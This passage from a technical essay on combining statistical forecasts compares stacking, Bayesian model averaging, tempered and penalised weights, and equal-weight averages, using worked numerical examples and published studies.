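3. Find the weights that maximise the average log score of the mixture,

$$\max_{w}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1 .$$

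4. Fit every model to all the data and average the forecasts with those weights.

Scoring each observation with a model fitted to the others prevents a model from getting a high weight by memorising the data. The earlier decision tree with one leaf for each of its 20 training examples had a likelihood of 1. When an example is left out, its leaf is empty, so the tree predicts 50 percent. Its total log score is then −13.9, which is worse than the score of about −11 for the tree with a single leaf.

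Refitting every model $n$ times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once. The leave-one-out density equals 1 divided by the posterior average of $1/p(y_i \mid \theta)$, which they estimate from posterior samples. A few samples that predict $y_i$ very badly can dominate this average, so they smooth the largest fifth of the values with a fitted curve. They also use the curve's shape to detect unreliable estimates, and in those cases they refit the model without the observation.

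A simple condition describes the best weights. Suppose the analyst moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight to model $k$ and scales the other weights down to match. The average log score changes by $\varepsilon$ times

$$\frac1n \sum_i \frac{p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)}{\sum_l w_l\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_l)} - 1 .$$

At the best weights, this is zero for every model with a positive weight and zero or negative for the rest. A model therefore gets weight by predicting well what the rest of the mixture predicts badly, even if its own total score is poor.

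The two coin models from earlier, which put the probability of heads at 50 and 60 percent, have no parameters, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their forecasts. If 57 percent of the tosses are heads, the best mixture forecasts 0.57, which requires weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Tosses | BMA weight on the 60% model | BMA forecast | Stacking weight on the 60% model | Stacking forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
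| 100 | 0.69 | 0.569 | 0.70 | 0.570 |
| 1,000 | 0.9997 | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.570 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 0.600 | 0.70 | 0.570 |

BMA's weights happen to be close to the best mixture at 100 tosses, but they move past it as the number of tosses grows. The stacking weights depend on the share of heads, not the number of tosses.

With more data, the leave-one-out score of any fixed set of weights approaches its expected score on new observations, so stacking approaches the best mixture of the listed models. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, proved a version of this for point forecasts from Bayesian linear regressions and discussed how it extends to logistic regressions. Assuming that the true model was not on the list, they showed that the loss under the estimated weights, divided by the smallest loss that any fixed weights could achieve,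 tends to 1. Stacking can choose equal weights, so with a large enough sample it should not predict noticeably worse than a simple average.

### Eight normals, none of them true

Yao and colleagues drew observations from N(3.4, 1) and gave each method eight candidate models, N(1, 1), N(2, 1), ..., N(8, 1). BMA converges to N(3, 1), the candidate closest to the true distribution. We can calculate how much log score each method loses per observation relative to forecasting the true distribution.

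| Forecast | Loss per observation (nats) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on all eight | 0.68 |
| N(3, 1) alone, where BMA ends up | 0.08 |
| 0.62 on N(3, 1) and 0.38 on N(4, 1), where stacking ends up | 0.011 |

Stacking cannot reach zero, because a mixture of two normals is slightly wider than the true distribution. The equal-weight average does worst by far because it includes all eight candidates, six of which are poor. In 500 simulated data sets, stacking had a better log score than BMA at every sample size except the smallest.

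Yao and colleagues also tried the older form of stacking, which picks the weights that minimise the squared error of the averaged point forecast. It got the mean right but produced oddly shaped distributions, because many sets of weights give a mean of about 3.4. For example, putting 0.66 on N(1, 1) and 0.34 on N(8, 1) gives a distribution with two separate humps and almost no probability near 3.4.

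They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and kept adding copies of N(4, 1) to the list. Each copy has its own prior probability, so BMA shifts towards the copied model. If the 15 observations average 3.4, N(3, 1) has about 4.5 times the weight of N(4, 1), or 82 percent of the total. With ten copies of N(4, 1) on the list, the copies together have 69 percent of the weight, and BMA's log score gets worse although the copies add no information. Stacking doesn't change, because copies do not enlarge the set of possible mixtures.

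Copies of a model also affect an equal-weight average. In this example, copies of N(4, 1) would improve it, since N(4, 1) is better than most of the list, but copies of N(8, 1) would make it worse. One remedy for BMA is a prior that gives less probability to models that resemble each other.

### Regressions with the truth off and on the list

Yao and colleagues also simulated regressions with 15 weak predictors and samples of 5 to 200 observations. When each candidate model had only one predictor, so none was the true model, stacking had the best log score, even in small samples. BMA beat choosing a single model, but this advantage disappeared as the sample grew.

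In the other version, candidate $k$ had the first $k$ predictors, so the last candidate was the true model. In large samples, stacking and the other methods that use leave-one-out scores put nearly all their weight on it. BMA did not, and it predicted clearly worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients, which penalised the larger models too heavily. An experiment by Waxman and colleagues supports this explanation, since BMA predicted slightly better than stacking on a similar list after 1,000 observations were used to set the priors. So if the priors are poor, BMA can lose at a realistic sample size even when the true model is on the list.

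The same experiments included two compromises between BMA and stacking. Pseudo-BMA replaces each marginal likelihood with the product of the model's leave-one-out densities. This removes most of the sensitivity to priors, but the weights still concentrate because they are exponential in a total score. Pseudo-BMA+ recomputes the model weights many times, randomly reweighting the observations each time, and averages the results, much as bagged posteriors do. It predicted better than pseudo-BMA but worse than stacking in the single-predictor regressions.

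Yao and colleagues found that when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, the leave-one-out estimates were poor and the stacking weights became unstable. None of the seven methods they compared in these regressions was an equal-weight average, so the results do not show whether stacking would have beaten one.

### Spreading the weight without improving the forecast

The two real data sets in the same paper show how the weights differ but not which weights predict better, because neither example includes scores on held-out data. One has 94 data points on US Senate elections and 48 regressions, which use two highly correlated measures of how well a candidate's positions suit the voters. Stacking gave almost no weight to any regression with one of these measures, while BMA gave these regressions some weight. The other data set covers 3,020 households in Bangladesh that had to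 decide whether to switch from a well contaminated with arsenic. Stacking gave most of the weight to one flexible model and 0.09 to the simplest, even though the flexible model contains the simple one as a special case. The simple model helps at very short distances to a safe well, where the flexible curve behaves oddly.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* compares held-out scores. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, the language model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 statistical models from a text description. The researchers removed duplicates and models that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others. Higher scores in the table are better.

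| Task | Largest BMA weight | Stacking weights | Effective number under stacking | BMA log score | Stacking log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | 1.6 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 1.9 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 1.8 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put nearly all its weight on one model, and this made almost no difference to its score. In the flood task, stacking moved 41 percent of the weight to a second model, and the score stayed the same to three decimals. If the second model had given the held-out counties much lower probabilities than the first, the mixture would have lost up to 0.53 nats on each, and if it had given them much higher ones, the mixture would have gained. The two models were therefore almost certainly making nearly the same forecasts. In the hurricane task, stacking put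 its weight on three models, none of which was the one BMA weighted most heavily, and still scored about the same.

So a weight of 1.000 does not by itself mean that BMA has lost any predictive accuracy. Concentrating the weight on one model hurts prediction when the discarded models would have covered something that the top model does not. In the two-normal example, the loss is more than 3 nats per observation. Programs that one language model writes from one description may well be too similar to fill each other's gaps in this way. The flood score is also so low that none of the heavily weighted models can have predicted those counties well, and no choice of weights can fix that.

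The experiment would have missed a modest benefit, though, because it covered only ten counties with very uneven losses. The stacking objective also penalized moving away from BMA's weights, although the penalty was evidently weak in the hurricane task.

### Tempering the weights

A more direct way to reduce concentration is to raise each marginal likelihood to a power $\beta$:

$$w_k \propto p(M_k)\; p(y \mid M_k)^{\beta} .$$

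With equal prior probabilities, a power of $\beta = 0$ gives equal weights and $\beta = 1$ gives BMA. As $\beta$ grows further, the weight on the most probable model approaches 1. For models without free parameters, a power of 0.1 is equivalent to having a tenth of the data. With that power, the ten classifiers discussed earlier get the same weights after 100 examples as BMA gave them after 10, and the effective number of models is 6.3 instead of 1.12. A fixed power therefore only delays the concentration of weight on one model, and the weights stay spread out only if the power falls in proportion to $1/n$. In the coin example, a power of about $106/n$ reproduces the stacking weights of 0.3 and 0.7 at any sample size.

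With two models, some power always gives the best mixture, as long as the better model should get at least half the weight. With more models, there may not be such a power, because a tempered weight depends only on the model's own score. If the two-normal example had a second copy of the normal at 2, all three models would be equally far from the truth. A power low enough to keep the weights even would give each model a third, putting two-thirds of the weight on the mean of 2 instead of the correct half.

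An analyst who wants the best forecast can choose the power that gives the mixture the best leave-one-out score. This is stacking with only one number to estimate. Most published methods for choosing the power have a different aim. Jewson lists several, including some that calibrate the power so that intervals for the parameters cover the right values as often as they should. These methods usually apply the power to the likelihood inside each model, before integrating over the parameters.

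Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that tempering the likelihood is not the same as tempering the marginal likelihood. Under the approximation from the section on concentration, tempering the marginal likelihood shrinks both the gain in fit and the $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ penalty, whereas tempering the likelihood shrinks the gain in fit but barely changes the penalty, so it favours simpler models. With 100 observations, an extra parameter normally has to raise the log likelihood by about 2.3 to be worth including. At a power of 0.4, this threshold stays at 2.3 if the analyst tempers the marginal likelihood but rises to 4.6 if the analyst tempers the likelihood.

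Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power with an algorithm called SafeBayes. For each of a range of powers from 1 down to 1/256, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far. It then draws parameter values from that posterior and averages their individual log losses on the next observation. It picks the power with the smallest total. When the algorithm instead scored the averaged forecast, as a Bayesian would, it picked a power close to 1 and did not help.

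They tested this on regressions with 0 to 50 predictors, where the outcome depended on four of them. In the misspecified version, about half the observations, chosen at random, had all predictors and the outcome set to zero. These points lie on the true regression line, but the models assume the same noise everywhere, so they underestimate the noise in the other half. BMA put most of its weight on models with far too many predictors, and its squared error was very poor. Oelrich and colleagues also linked underestimating the noise in this way to overconfident weights. BMA recovered only in very large samples, and needed even larger ones when the models included up to 100 predictors. SafeBayes chose powers well below 1 and found the four-predictor model quickly. When the models were correct, BMA did very well and SafeBayes was only slightly worse.

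Unlike in the two-normal example, BMA's weight here went to models that were too complex, and the lower power helped by moving it back to the best simple one. Grünwald and van Ommen measured squared error, and they note that standard Bayesian forecasts are fine for an analyst who cares about the log score. In their experiments, the Bayesian mixture had a better log score than any single distribution on the list. They call the design "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

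### Penalised mixtures

Stacking uses no prior, which is part of why its weights are unstable in small samples. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* keeps the prior and changes the way the data enter. For models without free parameters, the two sets of weights solve these problems:

$$\text{BMA:}\;\; \min_w\; -\sum_i \sum_k w_k \log p_k(y_i) + \mathrm{KL}(w, \pi), \qquad \text{predictively oriented:}\;\; \min_w\; -\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i) + \mathrm{KL}(w, \pi),$$

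where $\pi$ holds the prior weights. As in stacking, the logarithm now applies to the mixture. The paper mostly uses the method inside one model, where the candidates are all the possible parameter values.

Its main theorem covers three cases when the sample is large enough. If the model is correct, the new forecast is at most slightly worse than the standard one, by an amount that shrinks with more data. If some mixture of parameter values predicts better than the best single value, the new forecast is strictly better. If a mixture reproduces the truth exactly, the new forecast's loss goes to zero, whereas the standard posterior keeps a fixed loss. In the theorem, the data have about as much influence as $\sqrt n$ observations would have under Bayes' rule, so the prior still matters at larger sample sizes.

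The spread in a predictively oriented posterior can show what a wrong model misses. In one example, researchers used a logistic curve to model the chance of success at each distance for 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The standard posterior concentrated around one curve, while the predictively oriented posterior had two peaks. The researchers suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, but note that the logistic curve may be too coarse and that these explanations are hard to distinguish with these data.

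The forecasting tests are more convincing. One used data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars to predict redshift, a measure of how far light has stretched on its way to us, from brightness in several colours. The new method had a better cross-validated log score than the standard posterior. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the standard ones were too narrow at high levels of confidence. The new method also predicted house prices better in 506 Boston census tracts, where the observations depend on their neighbours and the theorem does not apply.

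The main drawback is computation. The posterior has no formula, so the method simulates many interacting sets of parameter values that settle into the right distribution. A simple implementation needs careful tuning and is infeasible with many parameters. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be evaluated directly, which allows a much wider range of standard sampling methods.

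A related method handles lists of fitted models of any kind. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, starts from each model's optimism, which is how much worse its total log score is on new data than on the data it was fitted to. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each model's optimism $\mathrm{op}_k$, for example by five-fold cross-validation.
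2. Give each model a starting weight $\pi_k$ proportional to $\exp(-\mathrm{op}_k)$. A model with an optimism of 5 starts with about a twentieth of the weight of a model with an optimism of 2.
3. Fit every model to all the data and solve the predictively oriented problem above with these starting weights as $\pi$.

If all the weight had to go to one model, the method would minimise that model's training loss plus its optimism, up to a constant. It would then choose the same model as ordinary cross-validation. Vassend proves that, among a broad class of penalties, only the method's penalty has this property.

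In simulated regressions with 10 randomly chosen models, stacking did worst in very small samples, while the divergence-based weights did about as well as weights that are exponential in a cross-validated score. In larger samples, the exponential weights did worse than the other two methods, which did equally well. The divergence-based weights also varied least between repeated samples. Vassend then combined six machine-learning methods, including random forests and logistic regression, on 12 public data sets. The table gives the log loss on test data for some of these data sets (lower is better).

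| Data set | Cases | Divergence-based | Stacking | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Mean of all 12 | | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

Exponential weights, the kind BMA uses, beat stacking on the two smallest data sets and lost on eight of the other ten. On the largest data set they lost by 0.024 nats per case, a fair estimate of how much concentrating the weights worsens predictions when the models are six reasonable and fairly different classifiers. The overall gaps between the three methods are small, and the comparison again omits an equal-weight average.

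### Fitting one larger model

All of these methods fit the models separately and combine them afterwards. Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the stacking paper, prefers to build one model that contains the candidates as special cases. *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, his exchange with a reader, describes BMA over regressions with and without a predictor as a way to get some shrinkage, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. A larger model with an informative prior does this directly. Gelman accepts that averaging or selection can be better if the analyst has to use uninformative priors.

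In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements averaging 0.095, widening the prior brought the BMA forecast down almost to zero. A single model with a normal prior on the mean forecasts 0.086 if the prior's scale is 0.1, and 0.095 for any scale of 1 or more. The prior's width still affects the single model's forecast, but widening the prior does not push that forecast to zero.

Vehtari (2017), in *Bayesian version of Does model averaging make sense?*, uses 200 simulated counts and four strongly correlated predictors, only two of which affect the outcome. The regression with all four predicts much better than a model with no predictors, with a leave-one-out log score of −383.5 against −714.4. Yet the 95 percent interval for every coefficient includes zero, so an analyst might conclude that none of the predictors matters. Vehtari calls averaging the forecasts over this regression's posterior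 a kind of continuous model averaging. It needs no weights on separate models, and the posterior includes the uncertainty about which predictors matter.

Larger models have drawbacks too. Yao and colleagues compared stacking with a mixture model that estimates the weights and the parameters together, using three regressions with one predictor each and samples of 4 to 50 observations. The mixture model predicted worse than stacking at every setting and took about 30 times as long to run. This is a reason for caution about fitting flexible models to small samples, but it doesn't settle the argument with Gelman, because the comparison left out the obvious larger model. That model is a single regression with all three predictors, which is the process that generated the data. Yao and colleagues share Gelman's preference for a larger model where one is available, and recommend stacking for models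 that are hard to merge.

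## Why learned weights can also lose to equal weights

Much of the evidence for stacking comes from comparisons with BMA that leave out the plain mean. Economists have long compared fitted weights with the plain mean, and the mean often predicts better. In a 1989 review of the field, Robert Clemen asked why the simple average was so robust. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits James Stock and Mark Watson with naming the problem, which they described in 2004 as "the repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

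Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven countries, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable, and on average they did worse than a forecast from past growth alone. Combinations of these forecasts often beat that benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, depended least on how well each predictor had recently forecast.

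### The best weights on two forecasts

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts in 1969. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. The weight on the first forecast that gives the smallest error variance is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}} .$$

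Using a weight $w$ instead of the best weight $w^*$ adds $(w - w^*)^2(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12})$ to the error variance. This increase is proportional to the square of the distance from $w^*$, so weights near $w^*$ do almost as well.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.25 and an error covariance of 0.5, a correlation of about 0.45. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 0.8125, so knowing the exact variances and correlation would reduce the error variance by only 1.5 percent.

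An analyst has to estimate these numbers from past errors. With 20 past forecasts, the standard error is about 32 percent of the value for each variance and about 0.18 for the correlation. The estimates in the last row of the table are all within one standard error of the truth.

| Weights | First variance | Second variance | Correlation | Weight on the first forecast | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
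| Best | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Equal | | | | 0.50 | 0.813 |
| From the estimates | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.827 |

The estimates make the worse forecast look better, and the fitted weights do 0.015 worse than equal weights. The ideal weights would have done 0.0125 better than equal weights.

### How much data the weights need

We can calculate the average cost of such mistakes. The best weight is the slope from regressing the second forecast's error on the difference between the two errors, so the usual regression theory applies. If the errors are normal and independent over time, estimating the weights of $K$ forecasts from $n$ past rounds raises the expected error variance by

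$$V^*\,\frac{K-1}{n-K},$$

where $V^*$ is the variance under the best weights. In the example, this cost is $0.8/(n-2)$. It drops to 0.0125 at 66 past forecasts, which is more than 16 years of quarterly data.

More forecasts make the problem much worse. Suppose there are ten, five with error variance 1 and five with error variance 1.25, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. The best weights now give an error variance only 0.0025 lower than equal weights do, because a simple average already removes most of the error that the forecasts do not share. The analyst must also estimate nine weights instead of one. Fitted weights need about 2,000 rounds, or 500 years of quarterly data, to match equal weights.

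Unpredictable outcomes also increase the error from estimating weights. Adding noise with variance 4.5 to the outcome in the two-forecast example leaves the best weight and its gain unchanged, because the noise adds the same error to both forecasts. But $V^*$ rises from 0.8 to 5.3, so the break-even point moves from 66 past forecasts to 426. This may be why the puzzle is so common in economics, where much of the variation in growth or stock returns is unpredictable. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also reports an argument by Huang and Lee that weak predictors bring the best weights closer to equal. Weights estimated from old data can stop fitting when the economy changes.

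Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis studied the case in which the best weight is exactly one half, so fitting the weights cannot improve on the plain mean. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that the penalty for fitting weights is then approximately the average squared difference between the fitted combination and the plain mean. By the formula above, this penalty is about 6 percent of the error variance with 20 past forecasts. Smith and Wallis concluded in 2009 that the effect was not large but still explained the puzzle.

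Gerda Claeskens and colleagues described another problem in 2016. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, summarises their point that a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased if the weights are random. With two forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$, the bias is the covariance between the estimated weight and $f_1 - f_2$. If the weight and the difference have standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.1, and their correlation is 0.3, the bias is about 0.06. That adds 0.004 to the mean squared error, about a third of the reduction that the best weights would give in the example. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that the covariance can vanish when the weights and the forecasts come from different samples.

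With enough data, all these disadvantages shrink. But the guarantees Le and Clarke proved for model averages hold only in the limit as the amount of data grows, and the ten-forecast example shows how much data it can take to get close to that limit.

### Gains that the usual tests miss

Frazier and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the standard test for comparing forecasts rarely detects the advantage of better weights. They simulated a series that depends on its two previous values and combined two models that each use only one of those values. When the best weight was 0.25, the test found the fitted weights better than equal weights in fewer than half of the simulated samples at every sample size below 1,000.

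The test compares average losses, which change little near the best weight, as in the example above. Fitting the two models before the weights also gives the test statistic a different distribution from the one the standard test assumes. Frazier and colleagues derived a corrected test and tried both tests on samples of 5,000 observations in which the best weight was close to one half. The corrected test detected the advantage about 65 percent of the time under squared error and 69 percent under the log score. The standard test detected it 1 percent of the time under squared error and never under the log score.

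This explains why researchers often find no significant gain from fitted weights, but not why the simple average sometimes scores better. Error in estimating the weights is the more direct explanation for those cases.

Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models' parameters and the weights together, so that each model can adapt to what the others miss. They tried this on daily S&P 500 returns with two standard models of changing volatility, fitting on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and testing on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019.

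| Combination | Average log score per day |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Fitted weights, models fitted first | 3.3459 |
| Models and weights fitted together | 3.3596 |

Frazier and colleagues probably mislabel these scores as coming from the training data, because weights chosen to maximise the training score could not score below equal weights on the same data. On the test data, the one-step combination was significantly better than the other two, but the difference between equal and fitted weights could easily be chance ($p = 0.83$).

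Joint fitting needs plenty of data, so Yao and colleagues' small-sample results for a mixture model are a reason for caution here too.

### BMA in economic forecasting

BMA's weights are not estimates of the best combination weights, and in the two-forecast example they do worse than the fitted ones. If each model's stated error variance is correct, the log odds for the better model rise by an average of 0.11 per forecast. After 66 forecasts they average about 7.4, or odds of roughly 1,600 to 1, but they vary a lot between samples, so the worse model sometimes gets more weight. Either way, BMA usually puts nearly all the weight on one forecast, so its error variance is close to 1 or 1.25, compared with 0.8125 for equal weights.

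Jonathan Wright nevertheless found BMA competitive in two applications. In one, a 2009 paper on US inflation, he averaged regressions that each predicted inflation from past inflation and one other series. Earlier work had found that equal weights did consistently well on forecasts of this kind, but BMA was generally more accurate across several measures of inflation and different periods.

Wright's 2008 paper on exchange rates compared BMA with a forecast of no change, which is hard to beat. BMA had slightly smaller errors for most currencies and horizons, provided the prior shrank the estimated effects strongly towards zero. With that prior, its forecasts were very close to no change, so the result is weak evidence about how BMA compares with equal weights.

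A prior that expects small effects also keeps BMA's weights from concentrating. A common choice, the g-prior, centres each effect on zero and sets its prior variance to $\varphi$ times the sampling variance of its estimate. The forecast then uses a share $g = \varphi/(1+\varphi)$ of the estimated effect. For two regressions with one predictor each, which explain shares $R_1^2$ and $R_2^2$ of the variation in $n$ observations, the ratio of the posterior weights is

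$$\left(\frac{1 - g R_2^2}{1 - g R_1^2}\right)^{n/2} .$$

The table uses 200 observations and predictors that explain 5 and 2 percent of the variation.

| $\varphi$ | Share of the estimated effect used | Weight of the better model ÷ weight of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.3 |

An equal-weight average also shrinks effects. If ten regressions share no predictors, their equal-weight average uses only a tenth of each estimated effect. BMA with a tight prior therefore behaves much like an equal-weight average, but it can still give more weight to the better predictors. With a wide prior, BMA loses both the shrinkage and the even weights.

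As with the flood forecasts in the previous section, the choice of weights matters less when the models agree. In *Gaussian Processes for Inferring Parton Distributions*, Cahuana Medrano, Dutrieux and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how a proton's momentum is shared among the particles inside it. Infinitely many curves fit such data, so the answer depends on the prior. The researchers averaged over different priors, using weights from several information criteria (scores that trade fit against complexity). In tests on synthetic data, many very different priors recovered the true curve within their stated uncertainty.

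### Shrinking fitted weights towards equality

An analyst can also compromise by blending the two sets of weights:

$$w_k = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w_k ,$$

where $\hat w_k$ is the fitted weight and $\lambda$ is the share given to equal weights. With two forecasts, the best share is $s^2/\big(s^2 + (w^* - \tfrac12)^2\big)$, where $s$ is the standard error of the fitted weight. The blend should therefore lean towards the fitted weights only when their standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half. For the two forecasts with variances 1 and 1.25, the expected error variances are:

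| Past forecasts | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Best blend | Share of equal weights in the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.813 | 0.900 | 0.811 | 89% |
| 20 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.810 | 78% |
| 66 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.806 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 6% |

The best blend is never worse than either alternative, but its advantage over the better of the two is always less than 1 percent. In practice the analyst must also estimate $\lambda$, which loses some of this gain, though $\lambda$ is a single number however many forecasts there are.

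*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes a similar method that Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin proposed in 2019. The method adds a penalty that pulls the fitted weights towards equal weights, whereas ordinary penalties pull them towards zero. Related versions drop the weakest forecasts and average the rest.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for equal weights to be best. They minimise the error variance of the combined forecast if and only if each forecast's error variance, added to its error covariances with all the other forecasts, comes to the same total. The forecasts need not be equally accurate. For example, if three forecasts have error variances of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, the first has a covariance of 0.6 with each of the others, and those two have a covariance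 of 0.2, then every total is 2. The first forecast is the most accurate, but its errors overlap more with those of the others, so equal weights are still best.

Their method fits the weights on one period and chooses $\lambda$ on the next. They used it to forecast the return of US stocks over Treasury bills from 13 economic and financial predictors, with data from 1996 to 2019. At a one-month horizon, the blend beat the historical average for every way of splitting the sample, even when equal weights and fitted weights each lost to it. In the best case, the blend's squared error was 5.41 percent lower than that of the historical average. The chosen $\lambda$ was mostly near 1 at short horizons and fell at longer ones. At 12 and 24 months, fitted weights that emphasised recent errors did best. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to the end of 2024, the blend still led at one month,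 but the gains were smaller.

Bates and Granger also proposed a simpler rule, which ignores correlations and weights each forecast by the inverse of its recent squared error. In the two-forecast example, the rule would give the first forecast a weight of 0.56 if the variances were known. When the rule uses 20 past forecasts, the combined forecast has an expected error variance of about 0.815, close to the 0.813 of equal weights and well below the 0.844 of fitted weights.

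In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), inverse-error weights had a lower average error than equal weights and cut the worst-case loss from 9.7 to 2.8 percent. The weights stayed nearly equal except in the few cases where one of the three forecasts was clearly better. This is a good argument for departing slightly from equal weights, because a plain mean has no protection against a bad forecast.

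*The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes training a neural network to estimate the weights. The network learns from simulated series, each a mixture of two standard forecasting models with a true weight drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is trained to recover that weight.

### Restricting the weights

Constraining the weights works similarly to shrinkage. Zou and colleagues show that tighter constraints generally reduce the combined forecast's variance and increase its bias. Equal weights are the extreme case, because they leave nothing to estimate. Zou and colleagues compared four levels of constraint in simulations with 10,000 observations and 42 predictors. The table gives the mean squared error on test data for some of the settings. The noise variance is 1, so no forecast can have an expected error below 1.

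| Predictors | Candidate models | No constraint | Weights sum to one | No negative weights | Both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, uncorrelated | No shared predictors | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal, correlated | No shared predictors | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | Shared predictors | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Shared predictors | 60.0 | 153.8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

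In the heavy-tailed settings, a few extreme observations can dominate the fit, and even 10,000 observations were not enough to estimate free weights safely. Ruling out negative weights cut the error by a factor of 10 or more.

In the first row, requiring non-negative weights that sum to one raised the error sixfold. The 11 candidate models divide the 42 predictors between them, so each model captures a separate part of the outcome. The right combination adds the forecasts, with a weight of about 1 on each. Zou and colleagues did not test a plain mean, but it would have the same problem because it would give each forecast a weight of only 1/11.
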